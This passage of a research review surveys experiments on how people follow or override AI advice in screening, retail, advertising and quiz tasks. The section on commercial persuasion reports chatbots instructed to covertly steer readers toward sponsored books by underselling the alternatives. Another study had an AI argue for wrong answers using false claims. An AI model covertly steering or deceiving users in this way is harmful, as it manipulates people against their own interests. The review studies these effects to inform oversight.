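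Screeners' agreement with the AI rose more for rejections than for passes, but it also had more room to rise. Unaided screeners already passed 78% of the entries that the AI would pass, so advice could raise agreement by at most 22 points. It raised agreement by about 10 points, removing 47% of the disagreement. On objective rejections, a bare recommendation removed 56% of the disagreement and one with reasons removed 48%. On subjective rejections, the figures were 27% and 42%. Advice to reject was therefore not especially persuasive. *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, an article on the study by the consultancy Okoone, attributes the influence of rejections partly to negativity bias, the tendency to give bad news more weight than good, but these figures can be explained without it.

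Screeners resisted subjective rejections given without explanation more than any other kind of advice. In interviews, they said they often give an entry the benefit of the doubt when they see no clear objective reason to reject it. Most of the extra resistance disappeared when the advice included a paragraph of reasons, which seems to have given screeners the grounds they lacked.

These figures aren't comparable with the 72-point effect in the trial with professional analysts, because Lane and colleagues randomised whether people saw the advice, not which option it favoured.

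### Do written reasons weaken oversight?

Organisations add explanations to an AI's advice so that people can supervise the AI better, but Lane and colleagues found that the explanations make people more likely to follow its advice. They call this a paradox. The result shows weaker oversight only if people are checking less or letting more of the AI's mistakes through.

The evidence on checking comes from mouse clicks, recorded in three of the four sessions. People who clicked more on an entry were generally more likely to reject it. But when the AI recommended failing an entry on objective grounds and gave reasons, each 2.7-fold increase in clicks went with, compared with the pattern among unaided screeners, 33% higher odds of passing the entry against the AI's advice. Lane and colleagues interpret this as people looking harder and finding that the AI was wrong.

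That interpretation is plausible, but the study didn't randomise how much people clicked. Screeners who already disagreed with the AI might have clicked around for grounds to overrule it, so the disagreement could have caused the clicks. The pattern also didn't extend to subjective rejections, where the reasons had their extra effect. When people saw a subjective rejection without reasons, more clicking went with more agreement, so closer engagement doesn't always go with less deference.

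The click data don't show that reasons made people stop checking. Total clicks differed only slightly between the three conditions, and the difference could be due to chance. Decision times did not differ, but the countdown left little room for them to vary. Someone could also click just as often while thinking less, which a mouse tracker can't detect.

Expert ratings are a better test because they give some indication of whether the extra agreement was justified. External judges (four, according to Okoone) rated the entries, and the researchers checked whether screeners had passed the ones the judges liked. In every account of the study, people given recommendations without reasons selected better entries than people given no advice, and adding reasons brought no further improvement. By the judges' standards, then, the extra agreement produced by recommendations alone was justified on the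 whole.

The accounts differ on whether people who read the AI's reasons did better than people with no AI. In the 2024 version, they did worse than the group given recommendations alone, which also beat the unaided group. In the 2025 version, both AI groups beat the unaided group. In a newer text, which Wright (2026) describes in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, only recommendations without reasons led to an improvement. If all three versions are based on the same decisions, the answer probably depends on how the researchers scored quality, and it would be unwise to rely on any one version.

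The most direct evidence of harm comes from entries that the AI rejected but the experts rated highly. Screeners who saw only the AI's recommendation overrode it on these entries 80% of the time, compared with 40% for those who also saw its reasons. Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers, gives these figures in *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox*, an ESSEC Knowledge podcast from the business school where he teaches.

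That is a large drop in the behaviour that human oversight is supposed to provide, but it may rest on very few entries. Across all 28 entries that the AI rejected, people overrode it about 40% of the time when it gave only a recommendation and 35% of the time when it also gave reasons. If reasons made no difference to the other rejected entries, a 40-point fall on the good ones would produce this 5-point fall overall only if the good ones were about an eighth of the total, or three or four start-ups. Something unusual about those few applications, or about what GPT-4 wrote about them, could account for much of the effect.

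According to Okoone, the reasons also let fewer weak entries through, so they replaced one kind of mistake with another. That is probably a bad trade at a first screening, because a weak entry that passes only takes up some of a judge's time and can still be removed in later rounds, while a strong entry that fails is out of the competition. The trade would look better to an organisation with very few judges, and MIT Solve did ask for help because it had more entries than its staff could handle.

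So the claim holds in a limited form. The AI's reasons made people less likely to correct some of its wrong rejections, but the experiment doesn't establish that people stopped checking. The result also may not carry over to other tasks. *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes experiments in which an AI's written reasons improved people's answers to logic questions from a law school admission test, but did not help with visual puzzles. Readers can check an argument about a passage against the passage, but they have much less to check when the AI writes that an entry is not good enough to deserve a reviewer's time.

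### Working alongside the AI

MIT Solve's screeners received finished verdicts on other people's ideas. But when people develop ideas in conversation with an AI, that conversation can interfere with their choice between those ideas.

Przegalińska's *When working closely with AI backfires* describes an experiment on this that she ran with Jesús Mascareño, Burkhard Wörtler and Leon Ciechanowski, published in *Computers in Human Behavior Reports*. The participants were 221 employees in Germany and the Netherlands, from industries such as technology and consulting. Each worked with an AI agent built on GPT-4o to come up with business ideas, chose the best one and wrote a plan for carrying it out.

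The researchers randomly assigned people to one of two versions of the agent. One acted as an equal partner, opening the conversation, volunteering ideas and encouraging the person to contribute equally. The other spoke only when addressed and deferred to the person throughout. Trained raters then scored the quality of each person's choice. Scores averaged 2.76 out of 5 with the equal partner and 3.24 with the reserved assistant.

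Przegalińska attributes the harm to divided attention. People with the equal partner had to follow its suggestions, respond to them and evaluate ideas all at once, so they rarely had a chance to compare the options. The harm nearly disappeared when the ideas in a person's pool were highly original. Przegalińska's explanation is that original ideas are interesting enough to regain people's attention.

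Differences in the available ideas could explain both findings. People chose from the ideas their own session had produced, so the two groups had different lists. If the pushier agent led to weaker lists, people could have picked the best idea available and still scored lower. If every idea on a list was good, even a careless choice would have scored well. Giving both groups the same list after their different conversations would test whether the agents affected people's judgement, apart from the quality of their options.

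The experiment also had no group that worked without AI. It suggests that an assertive AI partner leads to worse choices than a reserved one, but it can't show whether either is worse than no AI.

Close collaboration, however, made the plans worse only among people who used little of the AI's output. People who relied on it heavily wrote better plans whichever agent they had. The same tool can hurt selection and help with the planning that follows, perhaps because an AI's step-by-step structure is more clearly useful to someone who has already decided what to do than to someone who is still deciding.

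### How steady are the human ratings?

Both experiments use human raters to define a good choice. If those raters would give different scores a few weeks later, some of the choices counted as mistakes aren't mistakes.

In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. In each round, every researcher rated six AI-generated ideas and one human idea, all related to their own field. The human idea was the same both times, and the researchers did not know it would be repeated.

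The repeated idea's average score rose by 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so there may have been no overall shift. Individual scores were much less steady, with a reliability of 0.59, where 1 would mean every researcher gave the idea the same score again.

Zhang and colleagues convert this into a practical threshold. The typical error in a single rating was 1.585 points. A change between two ratings contains two such errors, so the smallest change that counts as real with 95% confidence is

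1.96 × √2 × 1.585 ≈ 4.4 points.

A researcher who rates an idea 4 out of 10 in March and 8 in April may not have changed their mind about it.

The clearest finding is that people are inconsistent, so "drift" overstates what happened by suggesting movement in some direction. Their priorities were steadier than their scores, and the weight they gave to originality, feasibility and other criteria stayed about the same between rounds.

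The study also shows how this can mislead anyone who builds an AI to match human taste. After the first round, Zhang and colleagues tuned an AI evaluator to the researchers' ratings and used it to choose the AI ideas for the second. The new ideas seemed better, but the gain disappeared once the team allowed for the change in how people rated the repeated idea. This correction could hide a modest real gain, because it relies on a single idea per researcher and on the same noisy scores. Nearly half of the AI ideas also appeared in both rounds, which left less room for improvement.

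The word "wrong" needs care when describing the MIT Solve experiment. The drop in overrides from 80% to 40% concerns entries that experts rated highly. If there were only three or four of these, a second round of ratings might have produced a somewhat different set. Averaging several experts' scores removes some of this noise.

Averaging can't remove a preference that the experts share. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated AI-generated ideas based on their own papers. They favoured ideas that resembled their own, and cared more about whether an idea was probably true than whether it was new. If MIT Solve's judges had similar tastes, they would have given low marks to some promising but unconventional entries, and the experiment would have counted rejecting those entries as a success. GPT-4 could have learned the same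 preference from the previous year's decisions, in which case it would agree with the benchmark for a reason that has little to do with quality.

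## How does AI advice change business and buying decisions?

Raters' judgments of what counts as a good idea can change in three weeks. A business has firmer evidence in whether customers buy, but sales data are late and noisy. A shop that orders winter coats in June learns in January how they sold, and by then the weather and competitors' prices have also affected the result.

The company that runs an AI assistant is also more likely to gain from a buyer's choice than from an artist's. It can charge sellers whose products its shopping assistant recommends, but it usually earns nothing extra when a novelist using its writing assistant picks one ending over another.

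### When managers overrule the machine

Retailers were using software to recommend prices and stock levels well before LLMs, and they had to decide whether staff could overrule it. Leaving the software unsupervised is risky. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, in *Believing in Analytics*, recall that algorithms that set prices by tracking competitors once priced a textbook at $23 million. In another case, thousands of products went on sale at £0.01, which cost many small vendors up to £100,000. Almost any employee would have caught either mistake, so it makes sense for a manager to make the final decision on the software's recommendations.

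Managers who can stop an absurd recommendation can also change a good one. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) discusses a field experiment by Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha at a retailer of replacement car parts, where merchants could override a data-driven tool. Their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. Merchants increased profits on products whose sales were still growing, but lost money on mature and declining ones.

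Kesavan and Kushwaha's explanation, that merchants can have private information the tool lacks, fits the pattern. The tool can use ten years of sales records better than a person can, but a new part has almost no record, so what a merchant has heard from suppliers counts for more.

If that is right, a retailer could allow overrides only for growing products, rather than allowing or banning them all. The university's article suggests that buyers might choose which products to stock while the algorithm allocates them to stores. That would use the buyers' knowledge and leave them more time to negotiate with suppliers and look for new products. According to the article, what holds for car parts may not hold in another sector or at another time.

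Managers can also depart from advice for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* covers 19,417 item-store combinations at a supermarket chain, where managers consistently changed the orders an automated system advised. The study considers two possible reasons: managers may think the advice is poor, or their incentives may differ from the system's aim of minimising costs. Suppose a manager gets complaints about empty shelves but never about storage costs. That manager has good reason to order more than the system advises, even if doing so is a mistake for the chain, and better software won't stop the over-ordering.

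These older systems did not argue for their recommendations in conversation, as an LLM can, so the results may not carry over to LLM advice. The division of labour still exists, though. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues describe how algorithms at Zalando, a large European online retailer, price the vast majority of products while managers monitor the prices and can override them.

### Used-car prices, with the advice whole or split

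Overriding AI advice only helps if people can tell when it is wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested with used cars whether people do this better when they can see what the advice is based on.

The 240 participants lived in Germany or Austria and had some experience of buying or assessing used cars, but none were professionals. Each judged 16 real listings, with photographs, specifications and an asking price, and decided whether the price was reasonable or too high. Three car experts had decided the correct answers in advance. The advice came from GPT-5.1, which assessed each car three times, once from the photographs, once from the specifications, and once from both.

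Everyone saw the combined verdict. Half of the participants also saw the separate verdicts from the photographs and the specifications. Within each half, 60 people received written explanations and 60 did not. The researchers selected the listings so that the combined verdict was right exactly 75% of the time, whether or not the two separate verdicts agreed.

| Advice shown | Followed it when right | Overrode it when wrong | Correct decisions |
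|---|---|---|---|
| Combined verdict | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| Combined and separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| Combined verdict, explained | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| All verdicts, explained | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

Going down the table, people made more correct decisions mainly because they followed the AI more often, not because they got better at spotting its errors. The arithmetic shows why that was enough. If x is the share of right advice that people follow and y is the share of wrong advice that they override, then

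share of correct decisions = 0.75x + 0.25y

On average, splitting the advice raised the share of correct decisions by 4.9 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.1 points when the AI was wrong. Because the AI was right 75% of the time, the overall share of correct decisions rose by about 2.2 points (0.75 × 4.9 − 0.25 × 6.1). If the AI had been right only half the time, the same change in behaviour would have made decisions slightly worse.

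That 2.2-point gain could be due to chance. The explanations had a slightly larger effect, 2.9 points, which passed the test the researchers had registered in advance. The explanations did not significantly reduce how often people overrode wrong advice, but there was no sign they helped people tell right advice from wrong.

Showing people separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications changed their decisions only when the verdicts agreed. Participants took agreement as a sign that the advice was right, although in this experiment it did not make the advice more likely to be right.

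This is understandable, because two sources that agree are often more reliable than two that conflict, though the researchers had deliberately removed that connection in the experiment. Both verdicts also came from the same model, so their agreement is weaker evidence for a buyer than agreement between two independent mechanics.

All four groups scored below the 75% they would have reached by always following the AI. They overrode it on 30.5% of listings, and the AI was wrong on about 32% of those, compared with 25% overall. So people had some sense of when to doubt the AI, but not nearly enough, because with only two possible answers, overriding improves accuracy only when the advice is more likely to be wrong than right.

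The car-parts merchants may have done better on growing products because they had information that the tool lacked. The participants here had the same photographs and specifications as GPT-5.1. A buyer who had driven the car and heard a noise from the gearbox would have had a much better reason to override it.

### Making advertisements with an AI agent

Companies also use AI to produce things they hope will sell. Advertising is a good place to test how well this works, because researchers can run the finished advertisements and count the clicks. Ju and Aral did this on a large scale in *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025, revised October 2026).

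Researchers recruited 2,234 people in the United States to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. They randomly assigned 1,258 to work with an AI agent and 976 to work with another person. The teams had 40 minutes in a shared online workspace, where they could chat, write text, choose from seven stock photographs or generate new images. The agent, built on GPT-4o, could do everything a human partner could except submit an advertisement. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was human, but 94.5% of those who had an AI partner and answered a question about this afterwards guessed correctly.

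People with an AI partner shifted from writing toward managing. They sent 56% more messages than people with a human partner but made 73% fewer direct edits to the text. More of their messages were about the task, while human pairs devoted more of theirs to rapport and their feelings. The AI wrote about 58% of the text, compared with the 50% that each partner in a human pair averages by definition.

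Each person working with an AI submitted 50% more advertisements than each person working with a human, or roughly 5.8 compared with 3.8. But a human pair submitted about 7.7 between them, more than one person with an AI, so Ju and Aral describe the AI as a partial substitute for a second person. Both members of a human pair also had to confirm each submission, which probably slowed them down.

No one worked alone, so the experiment can't show how much the AI added to what one person could have done without it.

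A separate group of 1,168 people rated the advertisements from 1 to 7. Human-AI teams scored 0.32 points higher than human pairs for text and 0.14 points lower for images. Ju and Aral suggest that GPT-4o was good at writing but poor at judging which images would appeal to people, whereas two people could argue about a picture until both liked it. Raters said they were about equally likely to click on ads from either type of team. Text from the human-AI teams was more alike than text from the human pairs, as in most of the experiments on creative work.

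The researchers then ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X in January and February 2025. The advertisements appeared 4.9 million times and drew 7,546 clicks. The two kinds of team did about equally well on the share of viewers who clicked, the cost of each click, and how long people spent reading the report.

Each extra point of quality in an advertisement's text went with a 3.5% higher click rate and 5.5% more reading time. But the AI teams' advantage in text was only a third of a point, and the average click rate was 0.14%, so this would bring them only one or two more clicks for every 100,000 times an advertisement appeared. Better images may have lowered the cost per click, which averaged $7.53, by about 18 cents per point of quality, but this result was marginal and could be due to chance.

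Commercial results can be a noisy measure of quality. The advertisements averaged fewer than four clicks each, far too few to tell whether any particular one was good. Even with all of them combined, the click rates are consistent with the AI teams having done anywhere from about 6% worse to 4% better than the human pairs. A small business that compares one advertisement written by a person with one written by an AI will learn almost nothing from the result.

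Ju and Aral also examined which working habits were associated with better advertisements. In teams with an AI, task-focused messages were associated with higher-rated text and images, and social messages with lower ratings. Teams that handed more of the writing to the AI tended to produce better text but less variety. The researchers randomly assigned partners but not these habits, so the people who gave clear instructions may have already been better at the job. The study used GPT-4o, which is well behind current models, and the finding that it was weak with images is probably the least likely to hold for newer models.

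### Buying on the advice of a chatbot

The AI agent in that experiment had no stake in which advertisement its partner chose, but a shopping assistant might have a stake in what its user buys. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured the effect of instructing a chatbot to favour certain products.

In two experiments, 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 titles. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing without any influence would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Any reliable excess over that comes from the promotion.

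One group of participants used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. The others talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The chatbot either listed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally, or had instructions to persuade people to choose the sponsored ones. In a second experiment, the persuading chatbot either came with a warning and "Sponsored" labels or had further instructions to hide its attempts to persuade.

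| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot that persuades | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot that persuades, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot that persuades and hides it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Moving from a search page to a chatbot by itself made little difference to how often people chose sponsored books. Persuasion made a very large difference, and the five models did not differ reliably in how well they persuaded. If a share m of people take whatever the chatbot promotes, and the rest choose a sponsored book 20% of the time by chance, then m + 0.2(1 − m) = 0.612, the total share who chose a sponsored book, and m is about 0.51. The chatbot could therefore have sent about half of these readers to whichever books its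 owner preferred. That share was about 26% when the chatbot hid its intentions.

To measure detection, researchers asked people whether they had noticed any steering and, if so, towards which books. The detection score is the share of the books they named that really were sponsored, with zero for anyone who noticed nothing. When the chatbot persuaded openly, only 22.3% of people reported any steering, but those who did were usually right about which books it favoured, so scores were low mainly because most people noticed no steering. When the chatbot hid its intentions, 14.6% reported steering.

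#### How the chatbots persuaded people

The chatbots praised sponsored books and tailored the pitch to the reader. They undersold the alternatives by adding caveats or describing them briefly and flatly. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. The chatbots rarely made outright false claims.

Criticizing the alternatives was more closely linked to people's choices than praising the sponsored books. The study didn't control when the models used each tactic, so this doesn't prove that the criticism caused the choices. But the criticism could plausibly explain why so few people noticed the promotion. Readers may discount gushing praise, but take a mild warning that another book starts slowly as honest advice.

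*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) found that a short request for a table defeated sponsored recommendations in tests on twelve LLMs. This may work because the model has to fill in the same columns for every product, which leaves less room to neglect some products. The study tested models rather than shoppers, and shoppers who don't suspect steering have little reason to ask for a table.

#### Did the labels work?

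The share of people choosing sponsored books was 5.7 percentage points lower with the warning and labels, a difference that could be due to chance. Salvi and colleagues conclude that labels like those on existing shopping sites are not enough, which seems right, since more than half of the people shown them still chose a sponsored book. But the data don't show that labels do nothing, because they are also consistent with a reduction of about 12 points. The comparison is also less reliable because the labelled and unlabelled groups took part in separate experiments about two weeks apart.

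The labelled group's low detection score of 35.1% is harder to interpret, because these people had been told about the promotion. Some may have read the label without connecting it to the chatbot's arguments, as the researchers suggest. Others may have thought that an openly declared promotion is not a bias.

#### Did people want the books?

After choosing a book, each person could keep it or take a dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no reliable difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots had genuinely convinced people, because those who had merely gone along would have taken the dollar.

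A less flattering explanation is that hardly anyone cared much about their choice. The books cost $7.40 on average, yet most people in every group preferred a single dollar to their book. If so, steered and unsteered readers would give up their books at similar rates, whatever the chatbot had done to their beliefs. Weak attachment may also help explain why the steering worked so well, since someone choosing between several acclaimed novels, with no money at stake, loses little by taking the one suggested.

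The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let people decide again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had talked to a chatbot that tried to persuade them, and by 1.2 points in the search group. Only about a third had kept a book at first, so a 5-point drop is roughly one in seven of them. Most people stood by their choice, but some evidently felt that the advice had misled them.

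Choosing a novel is a judgement call, so the experiment measures deference rather than overreliance. It shows that a chatbot's owner can redirect purchases without making buyers noticeably less satisfied. That could be nearly harmless to an individual reader but still matter a great deal to authors whose books the chatbot undersold. We don't know whether the effect would be as large for a laptop or a pension. People take more care with expensive purchases, which might weaken it, but the sponsored books in this experiment were chosen at random, and a real advertiser might strengthen it by targeting likely buyers.

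### Advertising inside chatbots today

Advertising in chatbots is now a large business. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, and by the end of August they were bringing in revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In October the company extended them to 26 more countries, for a total of 89. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports more than 100,000 advertisers so far and more than 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users. The advertisements appear on the Free plan and the cheaper Go plan, but not on Plus, Pro or Enterprise, according to The News International's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to more countries* (2026).

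OpenAI's central rule for advertising in ChatGPT, set out in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), is that "ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you". The company labels ads as sponsored and keeps them visually separate from the answer. It chooses them based on the conversation's topic, the user's past chats and their responses to earlier ads. Advertisers can't read the chats, and ads are not allowed near topics such as health or politics.

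Google is moving in the same direction with AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine. Sood (2026) reports in *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* that Google brought ads in AI Mode to ten more countries in late October, again with "Sponsored" labels. In the United States, ads can now also appear when people ask follow-up questions. Google says searches in AI Mode are three times as long as ordinary ones, so it learns much more about what each person wants.

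If the companies keep to these rules, their advertising will most resemble the setup in which the chatbot put sponsored books first and described all the books neutrally, which barely affected what people chose. The 61% figure is for what a chatbot could do if its owner told it to persuade, so it would be wrong to cite it as the effect of advertising in ChatGPT.

The difference between those two situations depends on instructions that users can't see. Salvi and colleagues point out that such a system is hard to audit without access to its objectives and logs, so an outsider would have trouble checking whether money had influenced an answer. OpenAI has a reason to keep its promise, since people who stop trusting the answers may leave, but it also now earns a lot of money from the companies whose products those answers discuss.

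Some newer formats let businesses persuade customers more directly. In September, OpenAI announced a test of Sponsored Agents (*Reimagining advertising with AI*). A person who clicks on an advertisement can start a conversation with an agent that the business sponsors. In November, Moore (2026) reported in *ChatGPT is adding verified 'Business Agents' to help you shop more effectively* that ChatGPT was also adding verified agents that connect businesses with customers.

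A shopper who clicks on an advertisement and talks to the seller's agent has a chance to know who it works for, as in a shop. In the closest condition of the e-book experiment, the chatbot tried to persuade readers but came with a warning and labels, and 55.5% of those readers still chose a sponsored book. But they were using a single assistant that also described the competing books. Someone who hears a seller's agent's pitch can go back to ChatGPT for a second opinion, which is useful only as long as that opinion remains independent.

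## When do people follow AI advice, and when do they reject it?

A shopper who checks a seller's pitch with ChatGPT still has to decide whether to believe its answer. Experiments on such decisions have found both algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation. The experiments compared different things, but that explains only part of the apparent conflict.

### Perceived ability and personal treatment

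Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, pooled 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants to find out when each reaction occurs. They argue that people prefer an AI to a human only if they believe that the AI is better at the task and that the task doesn't call for personal treatment. When both conditions held, people preferred the AI by 0.27 on a scale like the Hedges' g used for creativity; otherwise, they preferred the human by 0.50.

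A table in the supplement to the analysis splits the results further. Positive numbers mean that people preferred the AI, and the figures exclude eight outliers.

| | Personal treatment seems unnecessary | Personal treatment seems necessary |
|---|---|---|
| AI seems more capable than people | 0.27 | −0.43 |
| AI seems less capable than people | −0.47 | −0.36 |

An AI's ability alone is not enough to make people prefer it. They tend to favour AI for detecting fraud and resist it for therapy or job interviews. Jackson Lu, one of the researchers, explains in MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) that people want others to see them as unique, and they expect an AI to work by rote. Emotion doesn't seem to be the obstacle. Ability and the need for personal treatment together predicted when people would prefer the AI, but the prediction failed when the researchers sorted the tasks by how emotional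 they were instead of by how much personal treatment they needed.

This helps to explain the rest of the conflict. Dietvorst's participants thought less of the model's ability after watching it make errors, while Logg's participants could keep assuming that an algorithm would be good with numbers.

The analysis is a weaker guide to what people do with a chatbot, because its newest articles date from 2022, before most people had used one. It also compares AI with humans, whereas a novelist who is stuck is usually choosing between an AI's advice and none. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 results on consumers and found a small average aversion to AI (−0.21). They describe this aversion as changing rapidly and often caused by how researchers study it.

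### Track records and feedback

People can also learn how good an AI is by using it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how well they do this. University students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then received advice on five of them from an AI, in most cases by discussing the question with GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false claims.

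In the third experiment, with 420 students, the AI was either right in all of the first four rounds or wrong in all of them. In the fifth round, it always argued for a wrong answer to a question that the student had answered correctly with about 95% confidence. Some students learned the correct answer after each round, and others got no feedback. The table shows how often students who had conversations with the AI gave up their correct answer in the fifth round.

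| | AI had always been right | AI had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback after each round | 67% | 21% |
| No feedback | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, the AI's record made a large difference to whether people followed its advice, but without feedback, the gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. In an earlier experiment without feedback, students rated an AI that had always been right as making fewer errors than one that had always been wrong, but they followed both equally often.

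Jones and colleagues found that people's trust in the AI was high from the first round and fell only when feedback exposed mistakes, which fits Dietvorst's finding. The researchers had expected people to start out wary and to trust the AI more as it proved reliable. Creative work rarely offers feedback that would reveal bad advice, so an AI could advise an art director poorly on book covers for years without the director finding out.

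### Difficulty and doubt

Students were more likely to abandon an answer when they were less sure of it. In the first two experiments, their confidence on the last question averaged only about 22%. Without feedback, they adopted the AI's answer to that question about 89% of the time.

People who are confident in an answer can check the AI's argument against what they know. Jones and colleagues found evidence of this in the opening rounds of the same two experiments, which used questions that students felt sure about. When the AI disagreed with the students, it changed their minds 84% of the time if it argued for the correct answer and 57% if it argued for a wrong one. On questions where the students had little confidence, the AI was not reliably more persuasive when it argued for the correct answer.

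### Saying "I don't know"

Marcoccia and colleagues studied whether AI advice makes people less willing to leave a question unanswered when they don't know the answer. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Such details rarely appear in online text, and the model that gave the advice, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got them wrong.

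In Study 1a, 314 people answered six of these questions. Those without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for those who could ask the AI. The live model had sometimes failed to respond, so the researchers repeated the study with recorded answers. People then declined 44% of the time without AI and 3% when they could ask it.

The next three studies added financial stakes for some participants, who gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In Study 4, the advice appeared automatically beside each question instead of on request.

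| | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, paid | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, paid | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4, unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, paid | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In Study 2, among participants who were not paid for accuracy, confidence rose from 29.6 out of 100 without AI to 75.9 with it, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have given wrong answers to questions they would otherwise have answered correctly.

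The researchers predicted that payment would make people decline more often, and that access to AI would weaken this effect. The predicted interaction did not appear in any of the three studies. In Study 3, where the screen repeated the payment rule at every question, payment raised the share of declined answers by 9 percentage points without AI and by 6 with it. The AI itself had a much larger effect, about 30 points.

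Payment made people somewhat more careful. In Study 3, paid participants asked the AI about 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for unpaid ones. In Study 4, where nobody could avoid the advice, paid participants gave twice as many correct answers as unpaid ones, so they must have overridden the advice more often. But deferring to the AI was still expensive. Under Study 3's payment rule, the average participant would lose about 3 cents over six questions without AI and about 36 cents with it.

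The experiments don't show why people stopped saying "I don't know". They may have believed the AI, or they may have found it easier to copy the answer on the screen than to admit they didn't know. The second explanation is plausible for the participants who got a flat 30 pence and lost nothing by copying. It is harder to apply to those who lost money on every wrong answer.

### Cognitive surrender

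In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) define "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, which is deliberately handing over a task, as when using a calculator.

The experiments used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, 238 people could consult GPT-4o if they wished, and 121 worked without it. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made the AI give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random.

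People without AI got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People with access to it got 71.0% right when its advice was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on slightly more than half the puzzles. When they did, they followed correct advice 93% of the time and wrong advice 80% of the time. Access to AI also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, even though about half the AI's answers were wrong.

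The 80% figure overstates the AI's influence. The wrong advice was always the answer that people find tempting, and people without AI got more than half of the puzzles wrong, so many of those counted as following the advice would probably have made the same mistake alone. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm, although it understates it because it includes many puzzles on which people didn't consult the AI.

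The word "surrender" also describes a state of mind that the experiments didn't observe. Shaw and Nave counted someone as surrendering if they consulted the AI and gave its wrong answer. A person who read the AI's explanation closely and found it convincing would count the same as one who copied the answer without reading the explanation.

### Time pressure

Time pressure did not make people defer to AI more in Shaw and Nave's second experiment, even though it left them less time to check answers. About half of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The limit cut accuracy without AI from 46.9% to 32.6%. People with the limit consulted the AI on 50% of puzzles, against 54% for those without it, and followed its wrong advice 72% of the time, against 75%.

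Time pressure seems mainly to have made people worse at correcting the AI. Shaw and Nave combined their experiments and looked at cases in which someone had consulted the AI and received wrong advice. Under time pressure, the share who rejected the advice and found the right answer fell by about 12 points, to 6%. The share who rejected it but got the puzzle wrong rose by about 8 points, to 14%. The share who followed it therefore rose by only about 4 points.

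Time pressure also makes good advice more valuable. Among people who consulted the AI at least twice, those with 30 seconds per puzzle got 71% right when the AI was correct, more than double the share that people under time pressure got right on their own. A copywriter with an hour until the deadline may have good reason to use a slogan the AI suggests.

### Stakes

The film experiments suggest that higher stakes make people slightly more careful. Shaw and Nave found a larger effect in their third experiment, where some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. These participants overrode wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. They also followed correct advice slightly more often (92% against 88%), so they were better at telling good advice from bad.

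The experiment combined money with feedback, so it can't show which helped. The other studies suggest that feedback accounted for much of the effect. Money without feedback had modest effects in the film experiments, but feedback had a large effect on the students who argued with GPT-4.5, who were offered no money. Even with both, people followed most of the wrong advice they received.

If feedback is what helps people judge AI advice, raising the stakes of a creative decision may not help much. A publisher with a lot of money at stake on one cover has a strong motive to choose well, but gets no feedback on whether the AI's last ten suggestions were any good.

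### Expertise

Expertise did not consistently make people resist AI advice in these studies, even though an expert should be able to notice when advice is wrong and probably has a firmer first opinion. Forecasting experts gave an algorithm's advice less weight in Logg and colleagues' experiments. But the MIT Solve screeners' domain expertise did not reliably affect how often they followed the AI's rejections, and experience did not protect the professional analysts from their AI agent's randomly assigned lean.

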